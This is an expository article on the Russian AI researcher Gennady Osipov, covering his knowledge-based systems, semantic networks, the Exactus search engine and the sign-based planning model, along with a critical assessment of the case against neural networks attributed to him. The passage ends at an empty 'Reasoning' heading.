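# Gennady Osipov on the limits of neural networks and the hype around AI

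## Osipov's work on knowledge-based AI up to 2010

Gennady Semyonovich Osipov (1948–2020) was a Russian computer scientist who headed the Russian Association for Artificial Intelligence from 1996 until his death. He built programs that store knowledge in a form people can read, and people associate him with the view that neural networks alone do not understand, explain or reason. He died in July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released, so his writing does not cover it or its successors. The sociologist Gennady Vasilievich Osipov is a different person.

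A knowledge-based system is a program that draws conclusions from facts and rules written in a form people can read. A knowledge-based system that does part of a specialist's work is usually called an expert system. A neural network learns numerical weights from examples, and these weights determine its behaviour, rather than rules written by people. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has been the dominant method in AI since about 2012. A large language model is a large neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. A hybrid system combines learned neural components with explicit knowledge, logic or search. Much of the dispute between supporters of knowledge-based systems and supporters of neural networks is about explainability, the degree to which a person can learn why a system gave a particular answer. Some of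 it is about general AI, often called "strong AI" in Russian sources, which means AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do.

### Career

The fullest account of Osipov's working life is by eight of his colleagues (Grigoriev, Devyatkin et al., 2023), in *Искусственный интеллект и когнитивное моделирование* ("Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Modelling"). He took a physics degree at Rostov State University and ran a programming department in Makhachkala. In 1982 he defended his candidate's dissertation, roughly a PhD, under Dmitry Pospelov, one of the founders of AI research in the Soviet Union. Two years later he joined the new Program Systems Institute in Pereslavl-Zalessky, a town north-east of Moscow, and became its deputy director within a few years. The first national conference on AI took place there in 1988. Osipov also set up the country's first AI centre at the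 institute. The centre funded exploratory research with its earnings from applied systems.

In 1996 he succeeded Pospelov as president of the Russian Association for Artificial Intelligence. He moved to the Institute for Systems Analysis of the Russian Academy of Sciences in 2004, again as deputy director. His opinion was influential in Russia partly because of these posts. The association ran the national conferences, and Osipov edited its journal and later the Academy's journal on AI. He helped draft the national AI strategy on the Academy's behalf. He also wrote two textbooks, which Math-Net.Ru's *Osipov Gennadiy Semenovich* dates to 2009 and 2011. In 2018 he became the first director of the Russian Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which by its own account was his idea.

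### Getting knowledge out of an expert

An expert system needs rules, but experts often cannot state them. An experienced doctor may recognise a disease at once and still struggle to write down how. In the 1980s the usual remedy was a knowledge engineer, who interviewed the expert and turned the answers into code. Osipov first gave these interviews a fixed structure. Then, as Grigoriev and colleagues describe it, he developed a method of direct knowledge acquisition, in which the program itself drew out the expertise and stored it.

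He took the structure from psychology. The repertory grid is an interviewing technique based on the American psychologist George Kelly's theory of personal constructs, the private scales on which people compare things. In its standard form it runs like this:

1. The interviewer picks three items from the expert's field, for example influenza, the common cold and hay fever.
2. The expert says in what way two of them are alike and the third differs. Influenza and a cold are infections and hay fever is not, so "infectious or not" becomes a scale.
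3. Further triples produce further scales, such as high fever or itchy eyes.
4. The expert places every item on every scale, which fills in a table.

The interviewer then uses the table to choose the next questions. If two diseases have identical rows, the expert must be telling them apart by a feature that has not yet come up, so the interviewer asks for it. If two columns always agree, a rule may connect them, and the expert can confirm or reject it. Nobody has to ask the expert for a rule outright. Osipov's colleagues credit his group's progress in these years to replacing what they call programmers' "naive theory of the psyche" with psychologists' models.

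On this basis, Osipov developed the theory behind SIMER+MIR, a full set of tools for building systems from knowledge gathered from several kinds of source. A companion technology, MIRACLE, handled systems that change over time and whose behaviour people can describe in rules but not in equations. His group used these tools to build more than 20 applied systems in the 1990s and 2000s. They were used for technical, medical and psychological diagnosis, environmental monitoring, reading telemetry, and manoeuvring a spacecraft as it docks with an orbital station. Grigoriev and colleagues give no error rates for any of these systems, so the list is stronger evidence that there was demand for them than that they were accurate.

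### Heterogeneous semantic networks

The expert's answers are stored in a semantic network, which represents knowledge as concepts joined by labelled links. The simplest networks use only a few labels, such as "is a kind of" and "is part of". Osipov's heterogeneous semantic network has many distinct types of relation. Mathematically, it is a set of concepts with a family of binary relations defined on it, each relation being a set of ordered pairs. Different types of relation support different inferences. If A causes B and B causes C, a program that detects C may be justified in checking for A. The justification is much weaker if A only tends to occur alongside B, and B alongside C.

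Osipov again drew on psychology for his heterogeneous semantic networks. Clinicians have long asked patients to compare pairs of concepts, and the answers reveal many sorts of connection, some of them hardly conceptual. Jean Piaget, Lev Vygotsky and Jerome Bruner all studied the phenomenon. Osipov distinguished considerably more relation types than the psychologists used, and he intended the networks for loosely structured fields such as medicine, where the facts can't be derived from a compact theory. Psychologists later adopted the format. In *Heterogeneous semantic networks in formal description of the organization of psychological structures*, Aleksandrov and Maksimova used such a network, with nine types of logical relation, to describe what players know of a strategic game. From 2014 Osipov built on these networks in his sign-based world model.

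### What counted as an explanation

The following example is an invented illustration and does not come from any of Osipov's systems. A patient has a fever, a cough, crackling sounds over the lower right lung and a shadow in the same place on an X-ray. A small expert system holds three rules:

- Rule 1: if there is fever and cough, suspect a respiratory infection.
- Rule 2: if there is a suspected respiratory infection and crackling over one part of a lung, suspect pneumonia.
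- Rule 3: if there is suspected pneumonia and a new shadow in the same place on the X-ray, diagnose pneumonia.

The program concludes "pneumonia" and prints the rules it used. Rule 1 derives a suspected infection from the fever and the cough. Rule 2 derives suspected pneumonia from the suspected infection and the crackling. Rule 3 derives pneumonia from that suspicion and the shadow. A neural network trained on thousands of patient records receives the same four findings and returns "pneumonia, 0.91".

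Both answers may be right, and the network may well be right more often over a year of patients. The systems differ when the doctor disagrees, for example because the doctor knows that the shadow is an old scar. With the expert system, the doctor can delete that finding. Rule 3 then no longer applies, and the program falls back to a suspicion of pneumonia, with its reasons still on the screen. With the network, the doctor can change the input and see how the score changes, but there is no reasoning step to dispute. The doctor can also inspect the weights, but no single weight corresponds to a medical claim.

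In Osipov's tradition, an explanation was a printout of the derivation itself rather than a commentary written afterwards. Grigoriev and colleagues say that Osipov's work on automating diagnosis led to a result backed by arguments. But the printout shows only which rules the program applied, not whether they are true, so a bad rule from a confident expert produces an orderly justification of a wrong diagnosis.

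### From a sentence to a network

In the early 2000s Osipov turned to text as a source of knowledge. *Relational-situational method for text search and analysis and its applications* (Osipov, Smirnov and Tikhomirov, 2008) combines his networks with the communicative grammar of Russian, a theory developed by the linguist Galina Zolotova. The theory's basic unit is the syntaxeme, a word or short phrase together with its grammatical form, its general class of meaning (such as person, thing, place or time) and its function in the sentence.

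Ivan Smirnov, a member of Osipov's school, shows why all three are necessary. His monograph on text analysis, *Интеллектуальный анализ текстов на основе методов разноуровневой обработки естественного языка* (2023), compares a sentence about a mother taking her child to school with a proverb about sins that lead to the abyss. In Russian both phrases use the same preposition and case, so grammatical form alone cannot distinguish them. The first phrase gives a direction because "school" is a place, while "abyss" in the proverb stands for a consequence.

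Relational-situational analysis runs in four stages. The program splits the text into sentences and words. It finds each word's dictionary form and grammatical features. It works out which words depend on which, and marks off the noun phrases. Finally it picks out the predicate word, usually a verb, and looks it up in a special dictionary, which supplies two mappings:

- (predicate, preposition, case, class of noun) → role of the phrase
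- (role, role) → relation between the two phrases

A workshop paper of 2013 by Osipov, Smirnov and colleagues, *Relational-Situational Method for Intelligent Search and Analysis of Scientific Publications*, works through the sentence "Oxygen arrives at tissues from lungs through blood". The predicate word is "arrives", and its dictionary entry leads to the following:

| Phrase | Role | Relation |
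|---|---|---|
| oxygen | subject | – |
| from lungs | ablative (starting point) | ABL (oxygen, lungs) |
| at tissues | directive (direction) | DIR (oxygen, tissues) |
| through blood | mediation (means) | MED (oxygen, blood) |

Another relation, TRA, links lungs to tissues as the two ends of a route. In the example's next sentence, "there it is spent on oxidation of various substances", the program links "it" to oxygen and "there" to tissues, and the two small networks become one. A search can then find that tissues use oxygen for oxidation, although neither sentence names all three. The full scheme had 65 roles and 35 types of relation between noun phrases.

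Osipov and colleagues tested the analyser on 200 single-clause sentences of the kind people type into a search engine. Precision (the share of its output that was correct) was 0.83, and recall (the share of correct answers it found) was 0.97. These are good figures, but the test was small and easy. It included no long sentences with several clauses, which are harder to analyse.

### Exactus

Osipov's group used the method in Exactus, a search engine completed in 2008 that accepted queries in ordinary Russian. It turned the query and every document into networks and compared them. Smirnov gives the score as a weighted sum of four measures, with weights that add up to 1. The measures are shared words, shared phrases, phrases that match in both role and main word, and matching relations.

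His example is the query "a berry grows in the forest", which becomes a relation of location, LOC (berry, forest). A document that contains only "birds live in forests" shares one of the query's three content words, so it scores a third on words. It scores a half on relations, because it contains a LOC relation and one of the two participants matches. The kind of search depends on the weights. If most of the weight is on the type of relation, the engine finds similar situations, and the document about birds ranks well. If most of it is on the participants, a sentence about going to the forest for berries does better, even though berries and forest play other roles in it. A question such as "where do berries grow?" becomes the same relation with the place left blank, and whatever fills the blank in a document is a candidate answer.

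In 2008 the group entered Exactus in ROMIP, a Russian evaluation seminar for search engines. The test used two collections, of 1.6 and 3.0 million documents, and about 30,000 queries. Assessors judged the results for about 500 of those queries. The results are reported by people who built the engine. Osipov and colleagues report that their algorithm had the highest precision and recall. Smirnov's published curves show Exactus leading both when one assessor's judgment is enough to count a document as relevant and when all the assessors have to agree.

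It is harder to say how much of the lead came from the semantic networks. Exactus also used ordinary statistical weighting of words, and Smirnov writes that no single factor explains the advantage. About 37% of the judged queries contained phrases with roles, and only 16% of those, or roughly 6% of all the judged queries, contained a predicate word. The verb dictionary at the centre of the method can therefore seldom have applied to a query directly. For the rest, the engine relied on other rules and on machine learning. The result supports the engine as a whole but is weak evidence for the hand-built part.

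### The cost of knowledge entered by hand

That dictionary also took the most work to build. A linguist compiled it by reading the contexts in which each predicate word occurs in a chosen set of texts. One entry covers a group of near-synonyms (go, crawl, run, stride), and a verb with several senses needs several entries. The linguist covered the most frequent words in texts on a given subject, so a new subject required more reading. Another language would have required redoing much of the work, because the underlying grammar describes Russian.

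Expert systems have the same problem. Direct knowledge acquisition saved the knowledge engineer's time, but an expert still had to answer questions. When medical practice changes, somebody has to find the affected rules, rewrite them and check that they do not contradict the others. A neural network instead requires training examples and computing power. Smirnov counts the need for large training sets and the impossibility of explaining results among the drawbacks of neural methods. He grants that deep learning is more accurate at detecting psychological distress from text, but argues that older methods are often preferable for this task because a psychiatrist has to know what a prediction is based on.

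Osipov's students later trained programs on annotated texts to assign the roles that had previously come from a linguist's hand-built dictionary.

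## What Osipov said about neural networks and general AI, 2001–2020

Osipov's reputation as a critic of neural networks is hard to trace to anything he said. A non-exhaustive search found no text of any interview with him. The biography by Grigoriev and colleagues contains no statement of his about neural networks, general AI or hype. The dated record consists of a passage from a 2001 article, the title of a 2018 talk and his part in drafting a government strategy in 2019. The closest to a full argument comes from Igor Sokolov, the director of the research centre where Osipov worked.

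### The 2001 article

In 2001 Osipov published "Искусственный интеллект: состояние исследований и взгляд в будущее" ("Artificial Intelligence: The State of Research and a Look into the Future") in his association's journal. In the passage that Grigoriev and colleagues quote, he calls AI an experimental science. The researcher builds computer models, compares their behaviour with one another and with a specialist's solutions to the same problems, and changes them to get a closer match. He adds that the researcher needs reasonable initial representations and models for the changes to improve results "monotonically".

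Monotonic improvement means that each change makes the program better, or at least no worse. In an invented example, a diagnostic program misses pneumonia in elderly patients, who often have little or no fever. Lowering the temperature threshold for everyone would catch some of these patients but also flag many people with colds. A programmer who starts from a model of how the body responds to infection, and how that response weakens with age, can change the rule for elderly patients alone. Osipov's colleagues say he worked this way, building his programs on a conceptual model he had already developed in detail.

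The passage does not mention neural networks. One can turn it into an argument against learning from data alone, but that is an interpretation, and it needs a second premise that Osipov does not supply:

- Premise: a program improves steadily only if its builder starts from a reasonable model of the subject.
- Added premise: a neural network starts from random weights, with no model of the subject.
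- Conclusion: a neural network will not improve steadily.

The conclusion is wrong as stated. Training changes the weights in small steps meant to reduce error, and the error usually falls. The added premise is also too strong, because designers build assumptions into a network's structure. For example, many image-recognition networks are built on the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture.

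A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. A network can improve on its training examples while getting worse on unfamiliar cases. Its designer then has less to go on than someone who wrote a set of rules and can look for the faulty one. Osipov may have meant something like this, but he wrote the passage about a decade before deep learning became dominant, so it cannot be his verdict on deep learning.

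On 22 October 2018, well after that change, he spoke at a Moscow conference on "Artificial intelligence and operations research", according to the Steklov Mathematical Institute's video library. Operations research is the mathematics of choosing the best plan under constraints, so the title suggests planning more than neural networks.

### The wider case against neural networks

The table sets out the views that people associate with Osipov. It is a reconstruction, and none of the rows quotes him.

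| Topic | Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Text follows the laws of language, but a neural network learns only statistical patterns in it | Neural networks process text without understanding it |
| Explanation | An explanation is the derivation of an answer, and a network's weights contain no derivation | Neural networks cannot explain their answers |
| Reasoning | Reasoning is the application of inference rules to stated facts, and a network does arithmetic on weights | Neural networks do not reason |
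| Hybrid systems | Networks find patterns well, while explicit knowledge supports inference and explanation | Researchers should join the two |
| General AI | Each existing method solves a limited kind of problem | General AI is not near |

Igor Sokolov makes parts of this case in *Теория и практика применения методов искусственного интеллекта* ("Theory and Practice of Applying AI Methods", 2019), an article published with the papers of a session of the Academy's general meeting. He also calls AI an experimental science. He lists Osipov among the heads of Russia's main schools of AI and cites his work on semantic networks, knowledge acquisition, planning and text search. The article is good evidence of how AI was seen at Osipov's institution, but it was written by Sokolov, not Osipov.

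### Understanding and explanation

Sokolov is most critical of work on text. He complains that much of what passes for intelligent text analysis ignores the linguistic nature of text and relies instead on probabilistic measurements or, at best, the analysis of sequences of symbols. In his view the real task is to analyse text "at the level of understanding", using methods grounded in linguistics. His example of success is Osipov's search engine, Exactus. He concedes that many linguistic theories cannot be turned into working programs.

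This argument assumes that people have to supply a program's linguistics. If a program can learn grammar and meaning from the patterns in enough text, a statistical method need not ignore the nature of language. Sokolov does not consider this. He also does not single out neural networks, and his complaint applies equally to a search engine that counts words.

On explanation, the evidence from Osipov's side is the design of his diagnostic programs. Sokolov does not discuss whether neural networks can explain themselves, but he complicates the comparison by observing that human experts' accounts of their thinking usually have gaps and often do not match what they do. He calls this the expert's "cognitive defence". He says it appeared when a knowledge engineer asked the questions and "switched off" when Osipov's kind of automated interview replaced the engineer.

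So a doctor's explanation of a diagnosis may also be a poor record of how the doctor reached it. The lack of a printed derivation is a weak reason to say that a neural network doesn't understand its subject, because the same reasoning would imply that the doctor doesn't either.

### Reasoning and learning from data

Whether neural networks reason depends heavily on what counts as reasoning. Sokolov describes a rule as a triple

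r = ⟨C, A, D⟩

where C is a condition, A is the set of facts the rule adds and D is the set of facts it deletes. A robot's rule for carrying a box through a door might have the condition "the box is in room 1 and the door is open". It would add "the box is in room 2" and delete "the box is in room 1". The program keeps applying rules to its current list of facts until it reaches the goal or no rule applies. Nobody has to write out the solution in advance. The program does need a way to choose when several rules apply at once, and Sokolov admits that there is no exact answer to this, only rules of thumb.

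Osipov treats machine learning separately, as one of three ways for a program to acquire knowledge, along with interviewing experts and extracting knowledge from texts. He describes neural networks as special computational graphs that work by approximate optimisation. In this scheme, a neural network can supply material for reasoning but does not do the reasoning itself.

Other Russian researchers drew a similar boundary around AI. Gorodetsky and Yusupov (2020), in *Искусственный интеллект – наука и информационная технология* ("Artificial Intelligence: Science and Information Technology"), define AI as a field in which decisions rest on knowledge, and its content as the methods for working with knowledge. If "knowledge" means statements that people can read, this definition puts neural networks at the edge of AI regardless of what they can do.

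Sokolov's more substantial point is about induction, the step from observed cases to a general rule:

A(a₁), …, A(aₙ) ⟹ ∀x A(x)

If every pneumonia patient in a program's records had a fever, the program may conclude that all pneumonia patients do. A single elderly patient with pneumonia and a normal temperature would overturn that conclusion. Logicians call such inference non-monotonic, because adding a premise can remove a conclusion. (Osipov's 2001 article uses the word in a different sense, to describe steady improvement.) Deduction from fixed premises does not have this weakness. Sokolov therefore calls the results of data analysis "plausible" and those of deduction "certain", and he notes that more data can make a learned regularity either more or less credible.

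The point is correct, but it is no special reason to distrust neural networks, because it applies to every method that learns from cases, including the logical ones on Sokolov's list, such as decision trees. It also applies to experts, who learned many of their rules from patients they had seen. A knowledge-based system can deduce with certainty from the rule "all pneumonia patients have a fever" and still miss the elderly patient who has none.

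Explicit reasoning also has drawbacks. Sokolov points out that planning is PSPACE-complete even in the simplest setting, where only the program's own actions change the world. No known method is fast on every such problem, and the time required can grow exponentially with the problem's size. If the language for describing actions includes function symbols, which let a program build new terms without limit, planning becomes undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case.

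### Hybrid systems and general AI

Sokolov was not hostile to neural networks. One of his examples of AI in use is a service that the Magnitogorsk steelworks introduced in 2016 to use less ferroalloy, the iron alloys added to molten steel. The service used machine learning, including neural networks, and by his account cut costs by an average of 5% a year. Yet neural networks are not on his list of promising research directions, which includes "knowledge machines", reasoning over several kinds of data, and "hybrid" intelligence, by which he means people and machines working together.

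The evidence that Osipov favoured joining the two approaches is again indirect. His students were training programs on annotated texts by 2014, while he was still leading the school. Grigoriev and colleagues also describe work that combines machine learning with heuristic search, in which a program uses estimates to decide which options to explore first. The papers they cite for this work are from 2023, so they show what his students did later rather than what he recommended.

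Sokolov writes that serious researchers have not set out to reproduce human intelligence, "at least so far". This describes researchers' aims and implies no forecast, because a field can arrive at a result that few of its members were pursuing. Not everyone in Moscow shared the view. MEPhI's *A Servant, a Friend, or an Owner* (2019), an interview with Aleksey Samsonovich, a professor at the National Research Nuclear University, treats human-level AI as an active field whose specialists already faced ethical questions.

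### The 2019 strategy

President Vladimir Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy on 10 October 2019, in Decree No. 490. Grigoriev and colleagues do not say which parts of the draft Osipov worked on, so the wording may not be his.

Some of the strategy does resemble the case in the table. It describes neural network algorithms as extremely hard to interpret, and cites people's lack of insight into how AI reaches its results as one reason for low trust in the technology. It also includes explainability in the principle of transparency. The strategy is more ambitious about general AI than Sokolov was. It calls general AI a complex scientific and technical problem, but also makes creating it one of the aims of basic research.

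### Language models before July 2020

Osipov lived to see the first large language models. Google published BERT in October 2018, less than two months before Sokolov submitted his article. BERT learned from ordinary text by predicting hidden words, without a hand-built dictionary of the kind Osipov's group used. OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write fluent paragraphs, in February 2019, and published the GPT-3 paper at the end of May 2020, less than six weeks before Osipov died. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and could attempt a new task, such as translation, after seeing a few examples in its input. Grigoriev and colleagues record no comment by Osipov on any of these models.

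## The sign-based world model, 2014–2020

In his last years Osipov worked on how a robot could set its own goals. He wrote in *Sign-based representation as a basis of the actor's Model of the World* (2016), a conference abstract he wrote alone, that AI research did not even pose this problem, presumably because of the "limitations related to symbol-based formalism". He was criticizing the tradition he came from, not neural networks.

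A planning program normally receives its goal from a person and searches for actions that reach it. Its rules may contain the word "cup", but nothing connects the word to what a cup looks like or to anything a robot using the program has done with one. Researchers call this the symbol grounding problem, and Panov (2017), in *Behavior Planning of Intelligent Agent with Sign World Model*, wrote that it limits the use of existing planning algorithms.

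Osipov developed his answer with the computer scientist Alexander Panov, the psychologist Natalia Chudova and Yulia Kuznetsova. *Behavior control as a function of consciousness. I* (Osipov, Panov and Chudova, 2014) set out the model and a method of goal setting. The sequel, *Behavior control as a function of consciousness. II* (2015), dealt with planning. All four wrote the book *Знаковая картина мира субъекта поведения* ("The Sign-Based World Model of the Subject of Behaviour", 2018).

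### What a sign contains

The model starts from the theory of the Soviet psychologist Alexei Leontiev, in which a motive drives an activity, the activity consists of actions aimed at goals, and the actions consist of automatic operations. Leontiev also held that a person's representation of an object consists of an image, a cultural significance and a personal meaning. Osipov and his co-authors added a name to bind these three parts together and called the whole a sign. The cup example below is invented.

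| Component | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The word the group uses | "cup" |
| Image | Features for recognising the object | hollow, open at the top, has a handle |
| Significance | The group's accepted uses of the object | drinking from it, lifting it, washing it |
| Personal meaning | What this agent can do with the object, given its abilities and experience | "I lift the cup", if my gripper is empty |

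All members of a team share the significance, but their personal meanings differ. A robot without a gripper can have "lifting" in the significance of "cup" and no matching personal meaning. (The English translation of the 2014 paper sometimes swaps the two terms.)

The other main source is the German logician Gottlob Frege. In an 1892 essay, he distinguished the thing a name refers to from the way the name presents it. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it differently. Osipov and colleagues cite him when they equate the psychologists' image with whatever distinguishes a sign's object from other objects. They borrow from him loosely, since Frege's "sense" is the same for every speaker, while personal meaning in the model belongs to one agent.

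### The formal definitions

The 2014 paper uses three sets. P contains the features an agent can detect, M the significances and A the personal meanings. The notation 2ᴾ stands for the set of all subsets of P, so one member of 2ᴾ is a group of features. Three functions link the components:

- Ψₚᵐ: 2ᴾ → 2ᴹ leads from an image to a significance (this looks like a cup, so one can drink from it).
- Ψₘᵃ: 2ᴹ → 2ᴬ leads from a significance to a personal meaning (one can lift it, so I can lift it).
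- Ψₐᵖ: 2ᴬ → 2ᴾ leads from a personal meaning to an image (I need something I can lift, so I look for this shape).

Before the object has a name, an agent can make each of these steps separately, but only an outside observer could tell that all three concern the same object. Once the sign has formed, going round the loop leads back to the start:

Ψₐᵖ(Ψₘᵃ(Ψₚᵐ(p))) = p

To form a sign, the agent first builds a rough percept and infers a use for the object from earlier cases. It then gets a name and a significance from its culture through language, so on this account no sign can form outside a culture. If the inferred use is too far from the cultural one, the agent goes back to perception. Otherwise, it attaches the name to the percept, which becomes the image, and then to its own experience of the object, which becomes the personal meaning.

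The images, significances and personal meanings each form a heterogeneous semantic network, the format Osipov had devised decades earlier. Images, for example, can be equivalent, similar or opposed, or one can include another. If the images of a cup and a glass are similar, the program can keep only their common features to create the image of a new, more general sign, such as "vessel".

Osipov and Panov (2017), in *Relationships and operations in agent's sign-based model of the world*, developed the relations and operations further. Panov (2019), in *Goal Setting and Behavior Planning for Cognitive Agents*, gives the version that the planning program uses:

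- z = ⟨e₁, …, eₜ⟩ is a causal matrix. Each column e is a list of ones and zeros, and each row stands for a feature. A one means that the feature must be present at that moment. Some columns can be marked as conditions and others as effects, so the same structure can describe an object or an action.
- s = ⟨n, p, m, a⟩ is a sign. Its name is n, and its image p, significance m and personal meaning a each consist of causal matrices.
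- Ω = ⟨Wₘ, Wₐ, Wₚ, R, Θ⟩ is the whole world model. The three W's are the networks of significances, personal meanings and images, R is the collection of relations between components, and Θ is the collection of operations on signs.

Panov and Yakovlev (2016), in *Psychologically inspired planning method for smart relocation task*, illustrate the matrix with a face. Successive columns might require a nose, a mouth, a right eye and a left eye, in the order a moving gaze reaches them.

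### Planning backwards

The planning algorithm, MAP, starts from the goal and works back to the present. A situation is itself a sign, whose personal meaning lists the facts that hold. Each pass has four stages:

1. S-stage: the program looks for actions it has stored from similar situations.
2. M-stage: it follows links from the signs in the current situation to general actions in the network of significances.
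3. A-stage: it replaces the roles in those actions with particular objects ("lift something" becomes "I lift the cup"). It drops any action whose effects are not all part of the current situation, and a rule of thumb, such as "do not repeat an action", narrows the choice further.
4. P-stage: it works out what must have been true before the action.

The P-stage follows a simple formula:

earlier situation = (current situation − effects of the action) + conditions of the action

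In another invented example, a cup stands on a book, which lies on a table. A robot with one gripper must put the book on a shelf and the cup on the table.

| Situation, starting from the goal | Action that leads to it |
|---|---|
| Book on shelf, cup on table, nothing on book, gripper empty | Put the book on the shelf |
| Robot holds book, cup on table, nothing on book | Lift the book from the table |
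| Book on table, cup on table, nothing on book, gripper empty | Put the cup on the table |
| Robot holds cup, book on table, nothing on book | Lift the cup off the book |
| Cup on book, book on table, gripper empty | None: this is the present situation |

The table's rows, from bottom to top, give the plan: lift the cup, put it on the table, lift the book, put it on the shelf. "Put the cup on the table" would also fit in the first row, but it leads only to longer plans, and MAP returns the shortest plan it finds.

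The signs are meant to keep the search small. The program follows links only a few steps out from the objects at hand, usually no more than five, instead of considering every action it has stored. The number of combinations can still grow exponentially. Panov's worst-case estimate grows as bʳ, where b is the largest number of candidate actions per pass and r is the number of passes.

### Setting a new goal

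The 2014 paper describes how an agent could get from a need to a goal. The example is the head of a software team who needs a means of living:

1. The motive, getting a means of living, leads to the personal meaning "get". To get it, the team leader must have something to sell that is valuable, in demand and new.
2. The program searches the images for something with these features. "Software" is valuable and in demand, but nothing in its image makes it new.
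3. The program looks for the missing feature under "new object", whose scenario begins with creation. The matching scenario for software begins with development.
4. "Develop" is one of the team leader's personal meanings for software, so the goal becomes to develop software.

The example is an illustration, not an experiment, and its input already contains much of the answer. The algorithm derives a goal from a motive but does not produce the motive, so somebody has to supply the need. The model must also already contain a sign for software with suitable features and scenarios.

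Panov built goal setting into the planner and called the result GoalMAP. It draws new goals from the agent's own experience or from the group's shared scenarios. In the first case, if the robot has a record that it once cleared the book but has not kept the individual steps, it can plan to "clear the book, lift it, put it on the shelf", then make "nothing on the book" a new goal and plan for that separately. In the second, someone who wants to be famous may know that people become famous by writing novels, and so adopt the goal of becoming a writer.

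Panov criticises a rival approach, goal-driven autonomy, because its first goal always comes from outside. GoalMAP also receives a goal as input, so it sets only intermediate goals. Setting these is useful, but it is a much smaller problem than the one Osipov said AI research had failed to pose.

### Tests with blocks and robots

The group tested the planner mainly in the blocks world, a standard exercise in which a program rearranges blocks on a table. Panov and Yakovlev wrote MAP in Python and compared it with planners that use standard search methods. All of them found plans of the same length, but MAP was much slower because it first had to build its network of signs. Panov and Yakovlev expected this overhead to matter less on harder tasks but did not test this.

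Kiselev and Panov (2017), in *Synthesis of the Behavior Plan for Group of Robots*, extended the planner to teams and called it MultiMAP. Each robot has a sign "I" for itself and a sign for each teammate, and these signs record who can do what. In their main example, blocks a and c are large and blocks b and d are small. Robot A1 can handle only large blocks and robot A2 only small ones. The task is to build a tower with a at the top and d at the bottom. Both robots work out the same plan:

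1. A1 picks up c and stacks it on d.
2. A2 picks up b and stacks it on c.
3. A1 picks up a and stacks it on b.

Each line covers two actions, so the plan has six steps. The results of all eight experiments are below. Kiselev and Panov give no units for time or memory.

| Test | Robots | Blocks | Steps in plan | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9.2 | 34.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 20.2 | 46.5 |
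| 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 61.6 | 83.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 114.9 | 130.6 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 14 | 321.9 | 307.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 731.8 | 503.1 |
| 7, without stored experience | 3 | 4 | 8 | 15.3 | 143.1 |
| 8, with stored experience | 3 | 4 | 8 | 7.8 | 49.7 |

Doubling the number of robots and blocks increased the time about 80-fold (tests 1 and 6). Adding a fourth robot more than doubled the time for eight blocks without shortening the plan. The model's best result is in the last two rows, where experience from an earlier task roughly halved the time and cut memory use by about two thirds, but this comes from a single pair of runs. Dividing the work was also easy, because Kiselev and Panov chose tasks in which only one division was possible and the robots never had to negotiate.

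Panov and Yakovlev's *Behavior and path planning for the coalition of cognitive robots* (2016) shows more clearly why the model separates significance from personal meaning, though its case study includes no measurements. Two robots have to reach the same area, and an obstacle blocks the first robot's way. Its planner finds "destroy" among the significances, because the team's knowledge includes the fact that such obstacles can be destroyed, but finds no matching personal meaning, because this robot cannot destroy them. The robot therefore sends a request to its teammate, which can, and the teammate adds the job to its own goal.

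The group also moved towards applying its work to robots. Osipov and Panov's slides, *Autonomy for IRS*, place the sign-based model at the top, "strategic" level of a robot's control system, above the levels that handle movement and immediate reactions. Kiselev (spelled Kiselyov in the English abstract) adapted the methods to a mobile robot platform, MP-RM Zarnica. *Intelligent Behavior Planning System for a Coalition of Robotic Agents* describes experiments on that platform with joint plans for moving around and handling objects.

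The blocks-world results don't show that the planner can handle large or unfamiliar problems. The largest task had eight blocks and four robots. People had described every type of object and every action in advance in a formal planning language, so no robot encountered an object it had no sign for or an action with an unexpected result.

### How far the model answers the case against neural networks

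The design builds an explanation into each plan, because a person can look up, for every step, the conditions that allowed it, the effects that made it useful and the robot that was able to do it. The standard planners that Panov and Yakovlev used for comparison also return a sequence of actions with stated conditions and effects, so the plan would be readable without the signs, which add a record of which robot can do what.

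The model's approach to understanding is ambitious, because the image is supposed to connect a word to what the robot perceives. That connection was missing in the planning experiments, since Panov states that the image components of all signs are empty in purely symbolic planning. His lecture slides of September 2017 list the automatic formation of a world model, including what objects look and sound like, among the open problems of AI. A year later, in *Formation of an image component of knowledge of the cognitive agent* (2018), he proposed an algorithm for building images, with the detection of abnormal human movements as its example. Neural networks were already good at recognising objects from raw data, so they could have helped most with the untested part of the model.

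Osipov seems to have accepted some of this. In *Rational behaviour planning of cognitive semiotic agent in dynamic environment*, published in English in 2021, he and Panov tackled symbol grounding by joining the planner to a reinforcement learning system, which learns from rewards by trial and error, and tried it in a game. This is better evidence that he favoured hybrid systems than anything in his public statements, although reinforcement learning does not require a neural network. A laboratory founded on his initiative in 2018 at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology went further, and its own description lists new neural network architectures alongside knowledge representation and planning. His students later used large language models to supply the significance of a sign.

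## How his claims stand against AI since 2020

Osipov never saw an AI system built after July 2020. Later evidence can be used to test the claims people associate with him, but not to establish what he would have thought of it.

The only one of these claims that is certainly his own is his 2001 remark that changes to a program improve it steadily only if the researcher starts from reasonable representations and models. Recent progress in mathematics mostly counts against it. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude, the language model of the American company Anthropic, tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. It failed, but according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) it improved a long-standing bound on a related problem. Three months later a mathematician working with Claude proved the hypothesis.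 Claude had learned most of its mathematics from data, not from a model of the subject written out beforehand.

Some evidence supports Osipov. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, points out that the proof relied heavily on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over several years (Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*). Such a library surely counts as a reasonable starting representation. Osipov's description of AI as an experimental science has also held up, since developers still compare programs with one another and with people on the same problems.

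The views on reasoning, understanding, explanation, hybrid systems and general AI are only associated with him.

### Reasoning

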